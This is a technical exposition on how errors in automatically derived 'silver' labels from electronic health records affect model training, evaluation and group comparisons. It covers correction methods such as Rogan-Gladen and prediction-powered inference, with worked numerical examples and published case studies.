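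Label quality still matters when the training set is large. Humbert-Droz, Mukherjee and Gevaert (2022), in *Strategies to Address the Lack of Labeled Data for Supervised Machine Learning*, trained models to find symptoms in more than 500,000 clinic notes, using the diagnosis codes from each visit as labels. With that many notes, a model's sensitivity no longer depended on how common the symptom was. Labels from data programming still raised sensitivity by 10% on average, although part of the gain may have come from a larger training set of more than 800,000 notes. Coders typically record a symptom only if no diagnosis explains it, so symptom codes are missing systematically, and adding more notes with the same gaps would not correct the errors.

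### Different error rates for cases and non-cases

Let a be the share of non-cases that a silver label wrongly marks positive, and b the share of cases that it marks negative. If these rates are the same for all cases and for all non-cases, a patient with features x has a positive label with probability

P(label = 1 | x) = (1 − b) × P(Y = 1 | x) + a × [1 − P(Y = 1 | x)]

= (1 − a − b) × P(Y = 1 | x) + a.

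The earlier formula for an imperfect anchor is the same equation with different symbols. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a general version in which a and b can differ from patient to patient.

With enough data, a flexible model trained on the silver labels learns the probability on the left. As with an imperfect anchor, the ranking is still correct as long as a + b is below 1. But the probabilities themselves are wrong, as a label with a = 5% and b = 30% illustrates:

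| True probability of the outcome | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 90% | 64% |

The model would estimate triple the true risk for a patient whose true risk is 2%, and understate the risk for a patient who almost certainly has the disease. A cut-off of 50% on its output corresponds to a true probability of 69%, so many patients who probably have the disease fall below it. Subtracting a from the output and dividing the result by 1 − a − b corrects it, but estimating a and b requires some gold-standard labels.

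If a + b equals 1, a positive label is equally likely in cases and non-cases, so it provides no information for telling them apart. Every method performed near chance in the simplest simulation by Hong and colleagues because the weak labels had this property.

The guarantee about ranking applies to an unrestricted model trained on unlimited data, and simpler models can do worse. Menon and colleagues cite a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that some common ways of training a linear model can produce one that performs close to guessing, even when the label errors are purely random.

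Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, trace part of the problem to the loss function, the penalty that training tries to minimise. Let ℓ(z) be the penalty when the model's score favours the correct label with strength z, so that the penalty for the opposite label is ℓ(−z). If a share t of labels is wrong, the expected penalty is

(1 − t) × ℓ(z) + t × ℓ(−z).

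For a symmetric loss, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K, and the expression becomes (1 − 2t) × ℓ(z) + tK. The errors shrink the penalty and add a constant, but they don't change the best score. Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove a similar result for the AUC when cases and non-cases have different error rates. In their experiments, symmetric losses did significantly better than many standard ones on corrupted labels. Logistic regression's loss is not symmetric. The scores from a symmetric loss can't be converted into probabilities, so it is better suited to choosing which charts to review than to estimating a patient's risk.

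### Errors that depend on the patient

In practice, a and b often vary with the patient's features. Someone who rarely sees a doctor gives the hospital few opportunities to record a disease, so a label based on codes is less sensitive for that person. Consider two patients:

| Patient | True probability | Sensitivity of the label | False-positive rate | Probability of a positive label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
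| Few visits | 60% | 40% | 2% | 25% |
| Many visits | 40% | 90% | 5% | 39% |

A model trained on these labels ranks the frequent visitor higher, although the other patient is more likely to have the disease. The model has partly learned to predict whose care is well documented. More training data would only make it produce the wrong order more consistently. If the features behind the errors also differ between the groups a study compares, the errors can bias that comparison too.

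Menon and colleagues consider label errors that are equally likely for a case and a non-case with the same features, and always less than 50% likely. They show that the probability of a positive label is then above 50% exactly when the true probability of the outcome is. A model trained on such labels can therefore still give the right yes-or-no answers at a 50% cut-off, even if it ranks patients wrongly. This helps little with a rare outcome, because almost every patient's risk is below 50%.

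They also prove that the ranking stays the same if errors are most common among patients whose status is truly doubtful and become rarer as the status becomes clearer, provided that the difference between the two error rates meets a further condition. In a test on images of handwritten sixes and sevens, they gave ambiguous digits the most label errors. With 30% of the training labels wrong, a linear model still classified 94% of the test digits correctly. With 45% wrong, its accuracy fell to 69%, while an algorithm designed for such errors reached 81%.

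The result is less reassuring for labels derived from codes. Human reviewers probably make most of their mistakes on ambiguous charts, but silver labels can just as easily be wrong on clear cases. For example, a patient treated at another hospital for an obvious heart attack may have no code for it.

### Features that also built the label

The problem is worst when the model can use the same information that produced the label, because it can then learn the labelling rule instead of the disease, as in polar labelling. Suppose the label is positive for patients with at least two diagnosis codes, and the number of codes is also a feature. Every patient with two or more codes gets a positive label, so for them the false-positive rate a is 1 and the false-negative rate b is 0. Everyone else gets a negative label, so for them a is 0 and b is 1. Because a and b sum to 1 for every patient, the label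 adds no information about the disease beyond what the number of codes already provides.

*Label leakage unmasked* (2026) describes this problem in models that screen for autism. In the public datasets it examines, a questionnaire score determines the label, and many models use the score or the individual answers as features. These models reconstruct the scoring rule and learn no independent pattern associated with autism.

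Agarwal and colleagues removed their keywords from the features for this reason, but closely related terms remained. The most heavily weighted feature was "diabetes mellitus" in the diabetes model and "infarction" in the heart attack model. The clinicians' reviews show that the models were still useful, which a test against the keyword labels could not have established.

PheNorm addresses this by hiding part of the label from the model during training. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, half of the 1,000 patients had the disease, and a random 20% of the silver labels were wrong. The label alone had an AUC of 0.80, and Binary PheNorm raised it to 0.91. But the ten other features, ideally combined, would give about 0.96 without the label. Training on a limited number of noisy labels explains some of the shortfall. The rest is probably because the model still gives too much weight to the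 label and learns too little from the other features.

Removing every feature related to the label avoids the problem but can discard the best evidence, such as the lipase value in pancreatitis. Keeping such a feature is reasonable if the model does better than the labelling rule alone when both are tested against gold-standard labels.

A similar problem arises when features are recorded after the outcome. Hospitals finalise diagnosis codes only after discharge, yet Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, found that 40.2% of published models for predicting outcomes in the same admission used these codes as features. In data on 180,640 patients, they showed that such codes can predict death in hospital very accurately. However, the most important codes included those for brain death and palliative care, which are not available in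 time for a useful prediction.

### Testing on silver labels

The effect of random errors on a measured AUC is easy to calculate. Take a model with a true AUC of 0.90 and test it on silver labels with a PPV of 0.70 and an NPV of 0.98. The apparent AUC is the chance that a random silver positive scores higher than a random silver negative. There are three kinds of pair:

- In 68.6% of pairs (0.70 × 0.98), the positive is a real case and the negative a real non-case, and the model ranks 90% of these correctly.
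- In 0.6% (0.30 × 0.02), both labels are wrong, and the silver positive scores higher only 10% of the time.
- In the remaining 30.8%, both patients are cases or both are non-cases, so the order is a coin toss.

Together these give an apparent AUC of 0.772. A formula by Charoenphakdee and colleagues simplifies to

apparent AUC − 0.5 = (PPV + NPV − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5).

The calculation assumes that label errors are unrelated to the model's score among patients with the same true status. Even a perfect model could then reach only (0.70 + 0.98) / 2, or 0.84, on these labels. The better of two models would still score higher, but a difference of 0.05 would shrink to 0.034 and take more test patients to detect.

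Errors that the model and the label share raise the apparent AUC, just as they raise accuracy. Suppose a model exactly reproduces a label that has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. The model's true AUC is 0.875, but its apparent AUC is 1.00. An apparent AUC above the ceiling, such as 0.90 in the earlier example, therefore suggests either that the model and the label share errors or that the estimates of PPV and NPV are wrong.

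Testing on silver labels probably made the XPRESS models look less accurate than they were. In cross-validation, the models matched the keyword labels for 84% of patients for diabetes and 87% for heart attack, but they agreed with the clinicians on 89% of patients for both conditions. The two comparisons used different patients, so the gap is only a rough estimate of how much the silver labels understated accuracy.

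Gold-standard labels avoid both problems, and a project that trains only on silver labels can use all its gold-standard labels for testing. The reviewed patients can stay in the training data, as long as the model never trains on their gold-standard labels. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, the AUC was 0.907 with these patients in the training data and 0.902 without them.

### Gestational diabetes in Dublin

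*Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records* (Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues, 2025) compared errors in training labels with errors in test labels, using real records from a Dublin maternity hospital. The silver label for gestational diabetes was a drop-down entry in the record, "diabetes developed during pregnancy". The reference standard was a list that the diabetes team updated whenever a glucose test confirmed a case.

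Among 37,651 pregnancies, the record and the team's list agreed on 3,388 cases and 32,928 non-cases. Another 771 cases appeared only in the record, and 564 appeared only on the list. Measured against the list, the label had a PPV of 81% and a sensitivity of 86%.

The researchers then trained logistic regression models to predict the condition from information available at about 12 weeks of pregnancy. They left out 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing. They reported the AUC and the average precision, which averages the PPV as the cut-off falls and the model finds more cases.

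| Training labels | Test labels | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital record | Validated | 0.817 | 0.451 |
| Validated | Validated | 0.817 | 0.450 |
| Validated | Hospital record | 0.814 | 0.395 |

Errors in the training labels made no meaningful difference, and three other types of model gave similar results. They also had little effect on calibration, because the false positives and false negatives nearly balanced. With a false positive rate (a) of 2.3% and a false negative rate (b) of 14.3%, the formula turns a true risk of 5% into 6.5% and leaves a risk of 14% almost unchanged.

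Errors in the test labels cut average precision by 12% but barely affected the AUC. Errors unrelated to the model's score would have reduced the AUC to about 0.75, so the women wrongly recorded as having gestational diabetes must have tended to have high scores. Some may really have had it, since the team kept its list by hand and could have missed cases.

The validated data include only pregnancies on which both sources agreed, which leaves out the women who were hardest to label. The last row of the table therefore differs from the others in its patients as well as its labels.

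Germaine and colleagues also added artificial label errors, changing the same percentage of each class. False positives did more damage than false negatives, partly because there were more of them. Non-cases made up about 88% of the data, so changing 10% of them creates more than seven times as many errors as changing 10% of the cases. As the researchers added false positives to the test set, average precision first fell and then rose. By the end, more than 90% of the test labels were positive, so even random scores would have had a high average precision.

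They conclude that errors in less than about 5% of records had no noticeable effect on training. This threshold may not hold for rarer outcomes. If only 1% of the women had gestational diabetes and the label had the same error rates, 2.4% of all labels would be wrong, below the threshold, but so would most of the positive labels (PPV 27%).

### Borderline personality disorder

Silver labels can produce a better model than a small set of gold ones. In *Development of a screening algorithm for borderline personality disorder*, Zang, Goodman and colleagues (2022) wanted to find undiagnosed patients. An expert rated the records of 456 patients with related conditions but no diagnosis of the disorder, half for training and half for testing.

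The silver training set had 20,592 patients. The 5,961 positives had a diagnosis code for the disorder, along with related conditions. The negatives came from undiagnosed patients whom a model trained on the expert's ratings had predicted to be negative.

| Training data | Patients | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's ratings | 228 | 0.783 | 0.716–0.849 |
| Silver labels | 20,592 | 0.836 | 0.776–0.891 |

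The intervals overlap, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but silver labels also gave better results with the other types of model the researchers tried. One likely reason is the number of silver labels. By the sample-size rule, 20,592 labels would be about as useful as 300 clean ones even if a random 44% of them were wrong.

The silver labels also added information, because the diagnosis codes reflect the judgement of many clinicians. Zang and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing the positives, both using predictions from the model trained on the expert's ratings. Both generally did worse, as expected if they mostly repeated what that model had already learned.

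But the codes also linked the labels to sex, which the expert had not considered important. Women made up 83% of the silver positives and 63% of the silver negatives, and the model gave female sex a large positive weight. Zang and colleagues suggest that women with the disorder may be more likely to seek treatment. If so, the labels are less sensitive for men, and the model will tend to rank men too low.

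The test is also limited because the "gold" labels are one expert's opinion, based on structured data without clinical notes. The AUC measures how well the model reproduces that opinion, and no patient had a diagnostic interview to confirm it.

### Updating silver labels during training

Some recent methods correct the silver labels during training. In *A Weakly Supervised Transformer to Support Rare Disease Diagnosis*, Greco, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this for pulmonary hypertension, high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, at Boston Children's Hospital. They had gold-standard labels for 531 patients and used 80% of them for training. They gave another 13,774 patients a starting probability from KOMAP, an automatic phenotyping method that they had calibrated with gold-standard labels.

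They trained a transformer, a type of neural network, on both groups and repeated the gold-labelled patients so that the silver-labelled ones would not outweigh them. After each round, the model's predictions replaced the silver labels, while the gold labels stayed fixed. The table gives the AUC and the PPV at a sensitivity of 85%.

| Method | AUC | PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Count of diagnosis codes | 0.845 | 0.651 |
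| KOMAP, the initial silver labels | 0.858 | 0.808 |
| XGBoost, a standard supervised model | 0.820 | 0.855 |
| Transformer with updated labels | 0.913 | 0.876 |

These results are promising but do not show that updating the labels helped. Greco and colleagues did not compare the transformer with a version that kept its original silver labels, so the gain could come from the network or from combining gold and silver data. They also had only 106 test patients, whom they split into two halves. They used one half to choose the best version of the model and the other to test it, then swapped the halves and averaged the results.

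For each patient, the training loss pushes the model's prediction p towards the label y with a force proportional to y − p. Once the prediction replaces the label, y equals p and the force is zero. If training continues from the same model, the silver-labelled patients add no new information at first and only hold the model near its previous predictions. New information has to come from the gold-standard labels, and if these include few patients of the kind that the silver labels get wrong, the updates are likely to preserve the errors.

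## How do label errors distort rates and comparisons between groups, and can this be corrected?

When researchers estimate or compare rates by counting silver labels, errors in the labels can nearly double a rate, hide part of a drug's effect, or make two groups with the same risk appear to differ. Researchers can correct much of this distortion if reviewers have read a suitable sample of charts.

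### Three distortions

All three follow from the formula for the share of positive labels, introduced with Binary PheNorm:

silver rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The table applies this formula to one group on its own and to two pairs of groups.

| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate | Silver rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single group | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5% | 9.25% |
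| Drug A | 0.80 | 0.95 | 20% | 20% |
| Drug B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Clinic 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 10% | 9.9% |
| Clinic 2 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 10% | 6.9% |

The single group uses the same label as the earlier PPV example, in which false positives slightly outnumbered true positives at this prevalence. False positives and missed cases would cancel out at a true rate of 33%. Below that, the label overstates the outcome's rate, and a true rate of 1% would appear as 5.85%.

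Patients on drug A have twice the risk of those on drug B, but the silver labels give a ratio of 1.6. The difference between the drugs shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7.5, because error rates that are equal in both groups multiply any difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.75 here. The ratio falls mainly because of false positives. With perfect specificity and the same sensitivity, the silver rates would be 16% and 8%, and the ratio would still be 2.

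Specificity therefore matters most when researchers compare the risk of a rare outcome. *Implications of outcome misclassification in risk effect modeling in cancer population studies* reports how label errors bias a regression coefficient, a measure of how strongly a risk factor is linked to the outcome. With a prevalence of 1.95%, a specificity of 99.5% biased the coefficient by −23%, and only 4% of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. When the outcome is this rare, about one positive label in five is false even at that specificity. A sensitivity of 90% had almost no effect at this prevalence. At a prevalence of 7.5%, the two kinds of error biased the coefficient by similar amounts (−7.4% and −6.3%).

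Many case definitions favour specificity. *Can the Use of Bayesian Analysis Methods Correct for Incompleteness* points out that they often require several pieces of evidence and that researchers rarely check how many cases they miss. Missed cases cause little bias in a risk ratio as long as the definition misses the same share of cases in every group.

Patients at the two clinics have the same risk, but the label finds 90% of cases at clinic 1 and 60% at clinic 2, so clinic 1 appears to have 1.4 times the risk. This is differential error, and a larger study makes it more misleading. With 200 patients per clinic, the gap could easily pass for chance, but with 10,000 it would be more than seven standard errors wide, and a researcher would report it with confidence. Differential error can also hide a real difference. If the true risk at clinic 2 were 15%, its silver rate would be 9.85%, almost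 the same as at clinic 1.

### Where differential error comes from

Some groups of patients leave less evidence in the record than others. Cross, Choma and Onofrey (2024), in *Bias in medical AI*, note that patients of low socioeconomic status receive fewer tests and drugs for some chronic diseases. They are also more likely to receive care at several institutions, which may use different record systems. A label built from one institution's records will therefore tend to miss more of their cases.

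Screening habits have a similar effect. Doctors may test patients with obesity for diabetes more often than other patients, so a smaller share of their cases goes unrecorded. A study would then overstate the link between obesity and diabetes.

Language and trust affect what patients tell their doctors. *When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 20 algorithms that use medical records to identify transgender and other gender-diverse patients. One of them, developed in HIV clinics in the Bronx, was significantly less accurate for Hispanic people. Its developers suggested that the clinics recorded less information about immigrants and people who do not speak English.

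Two of the algorithms were checked against patients' own answers. Sensitivity was 87% at a Boston health centre that specialises in the care of sexual and gender minorities, but 34% in the Veterans Health Administration. The algorithms used different data, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, comparing the two systems' silver-standard rates would partly measure how openly patients and clinicians discuss gender. Eleven of the 20 studies reported only a PPV, not sensitivity.

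Documentation can also depend on the treatment. Clinicians who prescribe trofinetide know that it can cause diarrhoea, so they probably ask about it at most visits. They may not record diarrhoea in patients who aren't taking such a drug. A comparison of the two groups would then exaggerate the drug's effect, even if the annotator read every note correctly.

### Asthma and diabetes in New York

People with more visits have more chances to receive any diagnosis, so two unrelated diseases can appear to be linked. Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, examined this problem in 454,612 New Yorkers aged 18 to 44. They estimated the odds ratio for diabetes (the odds in people with asthma divided by the odds in people without asthma) and used two national health surveys as benchmarks.

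| Source | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital records, uncorrected | 3.01 | 2.86–3.18 |
| Hospital records, missing-data correction | 1.79 | 1.67–1.92 |
| Hospital records, adjusted for number of encounters | 1.42 | 1.34–1.51 |
| Survey with interviews and examinations | 1.38 | 1.01–1.91 |
| Telephone survey | 1.23 | 1.09–1.40 |

Patients with a diabetes label averaged 45 encounters, while those without one averaged 14. The missing-data correction treats a patient's diabetes status as unknown unless the record contains enough information. Conderino and colleagues kept the 181,036 patients who had either a diabetes label or at least one note that reviewed symptoms of hormonal disease. This removed many people who seemed to have neither disease only because their records were nearly empty. The published counts imply that the odds ratio, unadjusted for age and other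 factors, fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

This correction relies on the strong assumption that every diabetes label is right among the patients who remain, and it may select sicker people. Adjusting for the number of encounters gave results closer to the surveys but has a different weakness, because both diseases cause visits. People who visit often but don't have asthma must have another reason to come, which may be diabetes. The adjustment can therefore hide part of a real association, although Conderino and colleagues expect this effect to be small.

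Without reviewed charts, the only evidence for either correction is that it moved the result towards the surveys. Those surveys covered the whole country, and the telephone survey relied on self-reported diagnoses. Some of the remaining gap may be a real difference between these patients and the general population.

The odds ratio for Latino compared with White patients was less distorted. It was 1.93 before correction, against 1.53 in the telephone survey, and the corrections brought it within 15% of the estimates from both surveys.

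### When both the exposure and the outcome are silver labels

In *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026) could compare the codes with a full chart review. They studied 1,026 cancer patients treated with immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours but can also make it attack healthy organs. They asked whether patients who already had an autoimmune disease were more likely to have these side effects.

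Using diagnosis codes to identify side effects gave a hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which they occurred over time between groups, of 1.53 (1.12 to 2.09). Chart review gave 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29), so the apparent increase in risk came from label errors.

| Label from codes | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with chart review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier autoimmune disease | 26.3% | 97.8% | 92.2% |
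| Immune-related side effect | 85.1% | 33.3% | 58.8% |

Only 80 patients had an autoimmune disease, so labelling nobody positive would have matched the charts as often as the codes did (92.2%). The codes correctly identified about 21 of the 80 and wrongly included about 21 others.

Unrelated errors in the two labels would normally have pulled the hazard ratio towards 1. Instead it moved well above 1, which suggests that the same patients tended to have both codes, perhaps because they had more visits. The rule for side effects may also have contributed, because it ignored only the categories of illness that reviewers had confirmed before treatment. If reviewers had rejected an old autoimmune code, the same code could reappear after treatment and count as a side effect.

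### Do language models make more errors for some groups?

There is some evidence that they do, but most of it comes from small samples or old models. *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2025) compared two fine-tuned language models with BioMedICUS, a rule-based system, for finding symptoms after COVID-19 in notes from Minnesota. The table shows macro-averaged recall for symptoms that patients had. This differs from plain sensitivity because rare and common categories count equally.

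| Annotator | Asian patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMedICUS | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

All three annotators did best for White patients and worst for Asian patients. Since the rules show the same pattern as the models, the cause may be the notes or the reference labels. The pattern could also be due to chance, because the test set had roughly 150 patients, about ten of them Asian, and all three annotators read the same notes.

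Larger models may perform more evenly across groups. In *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, Llama 3.3 70B had a PPV of 0.95 for both men and women. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B had an F1 of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients. Some groups were again so small that the results are only exploratory.

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) tested five language models on psychiatric screening, a different task from labelling hospital notes. All five classified depression more accurately in men than in women. However, accuracy can differ between groups even when sensitivity and specificity are the same, because it also depends on how common the condition is. If a model has a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90 in both sexes, and 20% of men and 40% of women are depressed, its accuracy is 86% for men and 82% for women. To detect differential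 error, researchers need to report sensitivity and specificity for each group.

Researchers sometimes cannot test how well a model performs in different patient groups. In *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, the hospital data controllers did not allow researchers to link documents to patient identifiers, so they could not test the models by ethnicity, sex or preferred language.

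If a model is known to be less sensitive in one group than in another, setting a separate cut-off for each group can reduce the gap without retraining. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records* reports that language-processing models were less sensitive to stigmatising language in the records of gender-expansive patients, and that adjusting the cut-offs afterwards narrowed the gap. However, equalising sensitivity in this way may leave the groups with different specificity.

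### Correcting a rate with sensitivity and specificity

The simplest correction turns the formula for the silver rate around. It is called the Rogan-Gladen formula, after Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen:

true rate = (silver rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the single group, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0425 / 0.85, or 5%. It gives 20% for drug A and 10% for drug B when applied to each separately.

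The formula needs accurate values of sensitivity and specificity for the patients in the study. Researchers may take them from published work or from their own chart review, but *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* stresses that the reviewed patients must be exchangeable with the study's patients, meaning that the label must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both sets of patients.

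Small errors in these values matter a great deal when the outcome is rare:

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 5.0% |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 2.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 7.2% |
| 0.60 | 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.9% |

A negative rate shows that the assumed values cannot be right for these patients, but the other rows all look plausible. *An Online Tool for Correcting Performance Measures of Electronic Phenotyping Algorithms* illustrates why a sensitivity as low as 0.60 is hard to rule out. If 2% of patients have a disease, 500 randomly chosen charts will contain about ten cases. Even if the label finds nine of them, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 0.60 to nearly 1.

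Comparing groups requires separate values for each group. Suppose a researcher pools the reviewed cases from clinics 1 and 2 and uses their average sensitivity of 0.75 for both. The corrected rates are then 12.0% and 8.0%, and the false ratio between the clinics grows from 1.4 to 1.5. Using the correct sensitivities, 0.90 and 0.60, would give 10% for both clinics.

### Prediction-powered inference

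Researchers can also avoid estimating sensitivity and specificity, and measure how far the silver rate is off in charts that reviewers have read. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference. For a rate, the formula in Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-based Inference in Electronic Health Record (EHR)-linked Biobanks with Clinically Informative Outcomes*, amounts to

corrected rate = silver rate in unreviewed patients − (silver rate − gold rate in reviewed patients).

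Suppose 9.25% of 100,000 unreviewed patients have a positive silver label. Reviewers read the charts of another 1,000 patients, chosen at random, with these results:

| Silver label | Reviewers found a case | Reviewers found no case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 49 | 45 | 94 |
| Negative | 5 | 901 | 906 |
| Total | 54 | 946 | 1,000 |

In the reviewed charts, the silver rate is 9.4% and the gold rate is 5.4%, so the silver labels overstate the rate by 4 percentage points. Subtracting 4 points from 9.25% gives a corrected rate of 5.25%.

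The silver labels do not need to be accurate, because the reviewed charts measure their net error. But if a model produced the silver labels, it must not have been trained on the gold labels of these 1,000 charts, as in any model test.

The correction removes the bias but does not necessarily make the estimate more precise than the reviewed charts alone. Its uncertainty comes mostly from the 50 charts on which the label and the reviewers disagree, nearly as many as the 54 true cases. A later version, PPI++, deals with this by giving the silver labels a weight w:

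corrected rate = gold rate in reviewed patients − w × (silver rate in reviewed patients − silver rate in unreviewed patients).

Setting w = 1 gives the original formula, rearranged, and setting w = 0 leaves out the silver labels. The best weight here is about 0.52.

| Method | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Silver labels alone | 9.25% | 9.1–9.4% |
| 1,000 reviewed charts alone | 5.4% | 4.0–6.8% |
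| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | 5.25% | 3.9–6.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 0.52 | 5.3% | 4.3–6.4% |

The uncorrected silver labels give by far the narrowest interval, but it is far from the true value. The original correction is hardly more precise than using the reviewed charts alone. With the better weight, the estimate is about as precise as one from 1,800 reviewed charts, so reviewers have about 800 fewer charts to read.

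### Augmented estimation for associations

The same approach works for an odds ratio or a hazard ratio. An augmented estimator fits the same regression three times: to the gold labels of the reviewed patients, to the silver labels of those same patients, and to the silver labels of everyone else. It then calculates

corrected coefficient = gold coefficient − w × (silver coefficient in reviewed patients − silver coefficient in the rest).

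Suppose the gold labels in the reviewed patients give an odds ratio of 1.49, which is a coefficient of 0.40 on the logarithmic scale that regressions use. The silver labels give a coefficient of 0.70 in the same patients and 0.55 in the rest. If the reviewed patients are a random sample, the gap of 0.15 is due to chance, and the gold coefficient is probably somewhat too high for the same reason. With a weight of 0.6 on the gap, the corrected coefficient is 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.31, an odds ratio of 1.36. The silver labels may badly exaggerate the association, but they do so in both sets of patients, so the exaggeration cancels out, even if the errors are differential.

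The weight depends on how closely the gold and silver coefficients vary together from sample to sample. If the silver labels contain no useful information, the weight is zero and only the gold labels affect the estimate. Xie and colleagues mention an extension that uses several silver labels for the same outcome, each from a different algorithm.

Their own method, MAPS, handles errors in both the exposure and the outcome, and uses patients for whom reviewers have checked only one of the two. They tested it on the immunotherapy patients by hiding most of the gold labels, repeating this 100 times. The average estimates stayed close to those from the full chart review. When about 15% of patients had both gold labels, the confidence interval for one class of treatment was 23.1% narrower than with the reviewed charts alone. For autoimmune disease, it was only 6.0% narrower.

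Narrowing the interval by 6% is equivalent to reviewing about 13% more charts, or 20 more than the roughly 150 that counted as reviewed. The gain is modest, but the codes for autoimmune disease missed three-quarters of the cases, and corrections of this kind save the most work when the silver labels are already good. They also need enough reviewed charts to estimate the weights. In simulations with gold outcomes for 10% of 5,000 patients, the 95% intervals from MAPS contained the true value 91% to 95% of the time.

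### If the reviewed charts are not a random sample

Prediction-powered and augmented estimates assume that the label errors in the reviewed charts represent those in the rest. Suppose the silver-label rate is 4 percentage points too high among the half of patients with long records and 1 point too low among the other half, whose disease often has no code. The overall rate is then 1.5 points too high, so a silver-label rate of 9.25% means a true rate of 7.75%. If reviewers choose only long records because they are more informative, the correction subtracts 4 points instead and gives 5.25%. That rate looks reasonable, and a reader couldn't detect the mistake from the calculation.

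Researchers can sample patients unequally as long as they know each patient's chance of selection. For example, reviewers might read 500 silver positives and 500 silver negatives. With the error rates from the earlier table, a correction that ignored the unequal sampling would subtract about 24 points and give a rate of −14%. Weighting each chart by the inverse of its chance of selection restores the right proportions and gives 5.3%.

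Researchers often do not choose who has a gold label. Shen, Isenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample*, studied whether high blood pressure leads to Alzheimer's disease. Only an autopsy can confirm the disease, and only some participants had agreed to one. Their method estimates each person's chance of having a gold label and weights the gold outcomes accordingly. It combines the result with an estimate from the silver labels, which divides the difference between the groups by sensitivity + specificity − 1, as in the Rogan-Gladen formula.

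This requires four assumptions:

- The model for who has a gold label is correct.
- Everyone had some chance of having one.
- Among people with the same blood pressure status and other measured characteristics, those with and without the disease were equally likely to have one.
- The silver label has the same sensitivity and specificity in everyone, so differential error is ruled out.

The third assumption would fail if, for example, people who noticed their memory getting worse were more likely to agree to an autopsy and the data did not record their symptoms.

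Chen and colleagues simulated studies in which some laboratory results were missing, as happens when doctors order a test for only some patients. They counted how often each method found an association where none existed, which should happen in 5% of studies. Filling the gaps with predictions, without correction, produced a false association every time, even when results were missing at random. Prediction-powered methods kept the rate near 5% in that case. When missingness depended on measured characteristics, the prediction-powered method that weighted for those characteristics still kept the rate near 5%, but the unweighted ones often exceeded it.

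Most methods failed when missingness depended on the result itself. In some of these simulations, however, an analysis of only the tested patients stayed near 5%, while the prediction-powered methods did not. Adding silver labels can thus invalidate an otherwise valid analysis.

### Errors that remain after correction

All of these methods treat the chart review as the truth, although it misses any event that is not in the records. If two groups have the same 10% risk, but the hospital's records contain 90% of one group's events and 60% of the other's, a correction that matches the chart review perfectly will still give rates of 9% and 6%. Adding another source, such as insurance claims, can narrow this gap if it covers both groups about equally well.

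The corrections also leave individual labels unchanged. A researcher can recover the correct rate of 10% at both clinics without learning which patients the label missed. If a hospital uses the label to decide who is offered follow-up care, 40% of the cases at clinic 2 will still go without it, compared with 10% at clinic 1. Helping those patients requires a more sensitive label or a lower cut-off at clinic 2, and staff to review the extra false positives.

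## How should a set of automatic labels be checked before use?

Researchers need to review charts with negative labels as well as positive ones, and to sample them so that the results apply to the whole population. Most of the effort goes into the negatives, because a few missed cases may be scattered among thousands of patients. Researchers should test the final version of the rules or prompt on charts they didn't use to write it. They also have to repeat the check when they use the labeling method at another hospital, or when the model or the notes change.

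### Why reviewing the positives is not enough

Reviewers who read only the charts with a positive label can calculate the PPV but not the sensitivity, because the cases that the label missed are all among the unread negatives. *Validity of algorithms for identifying five chronic conditions in MedicineInsight* points out that many studies review only the positives, which saves work but leaves the PPV as their only measure of accuracy.

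Suppose an annotator labels 10,000 patients, and reviewers read a random sample of charts from each group:

| Silver label | Patients | Charts reviewed | Cases found | Estimated cases in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 500 | 100 | 85 | 425 |
| Negative | 9,500 | 200 | 2 | 95 |

The PPV is 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.77 to 0.91. To estimate sensitivity, researchers scale each sample up to the size of its group. Each reviewed positive represents 5 patients and each reviewed negative 47.5, so the label found about 425 cases and missed about 95. Its sensitivity is 425 / (425 + 95), or 0.82.

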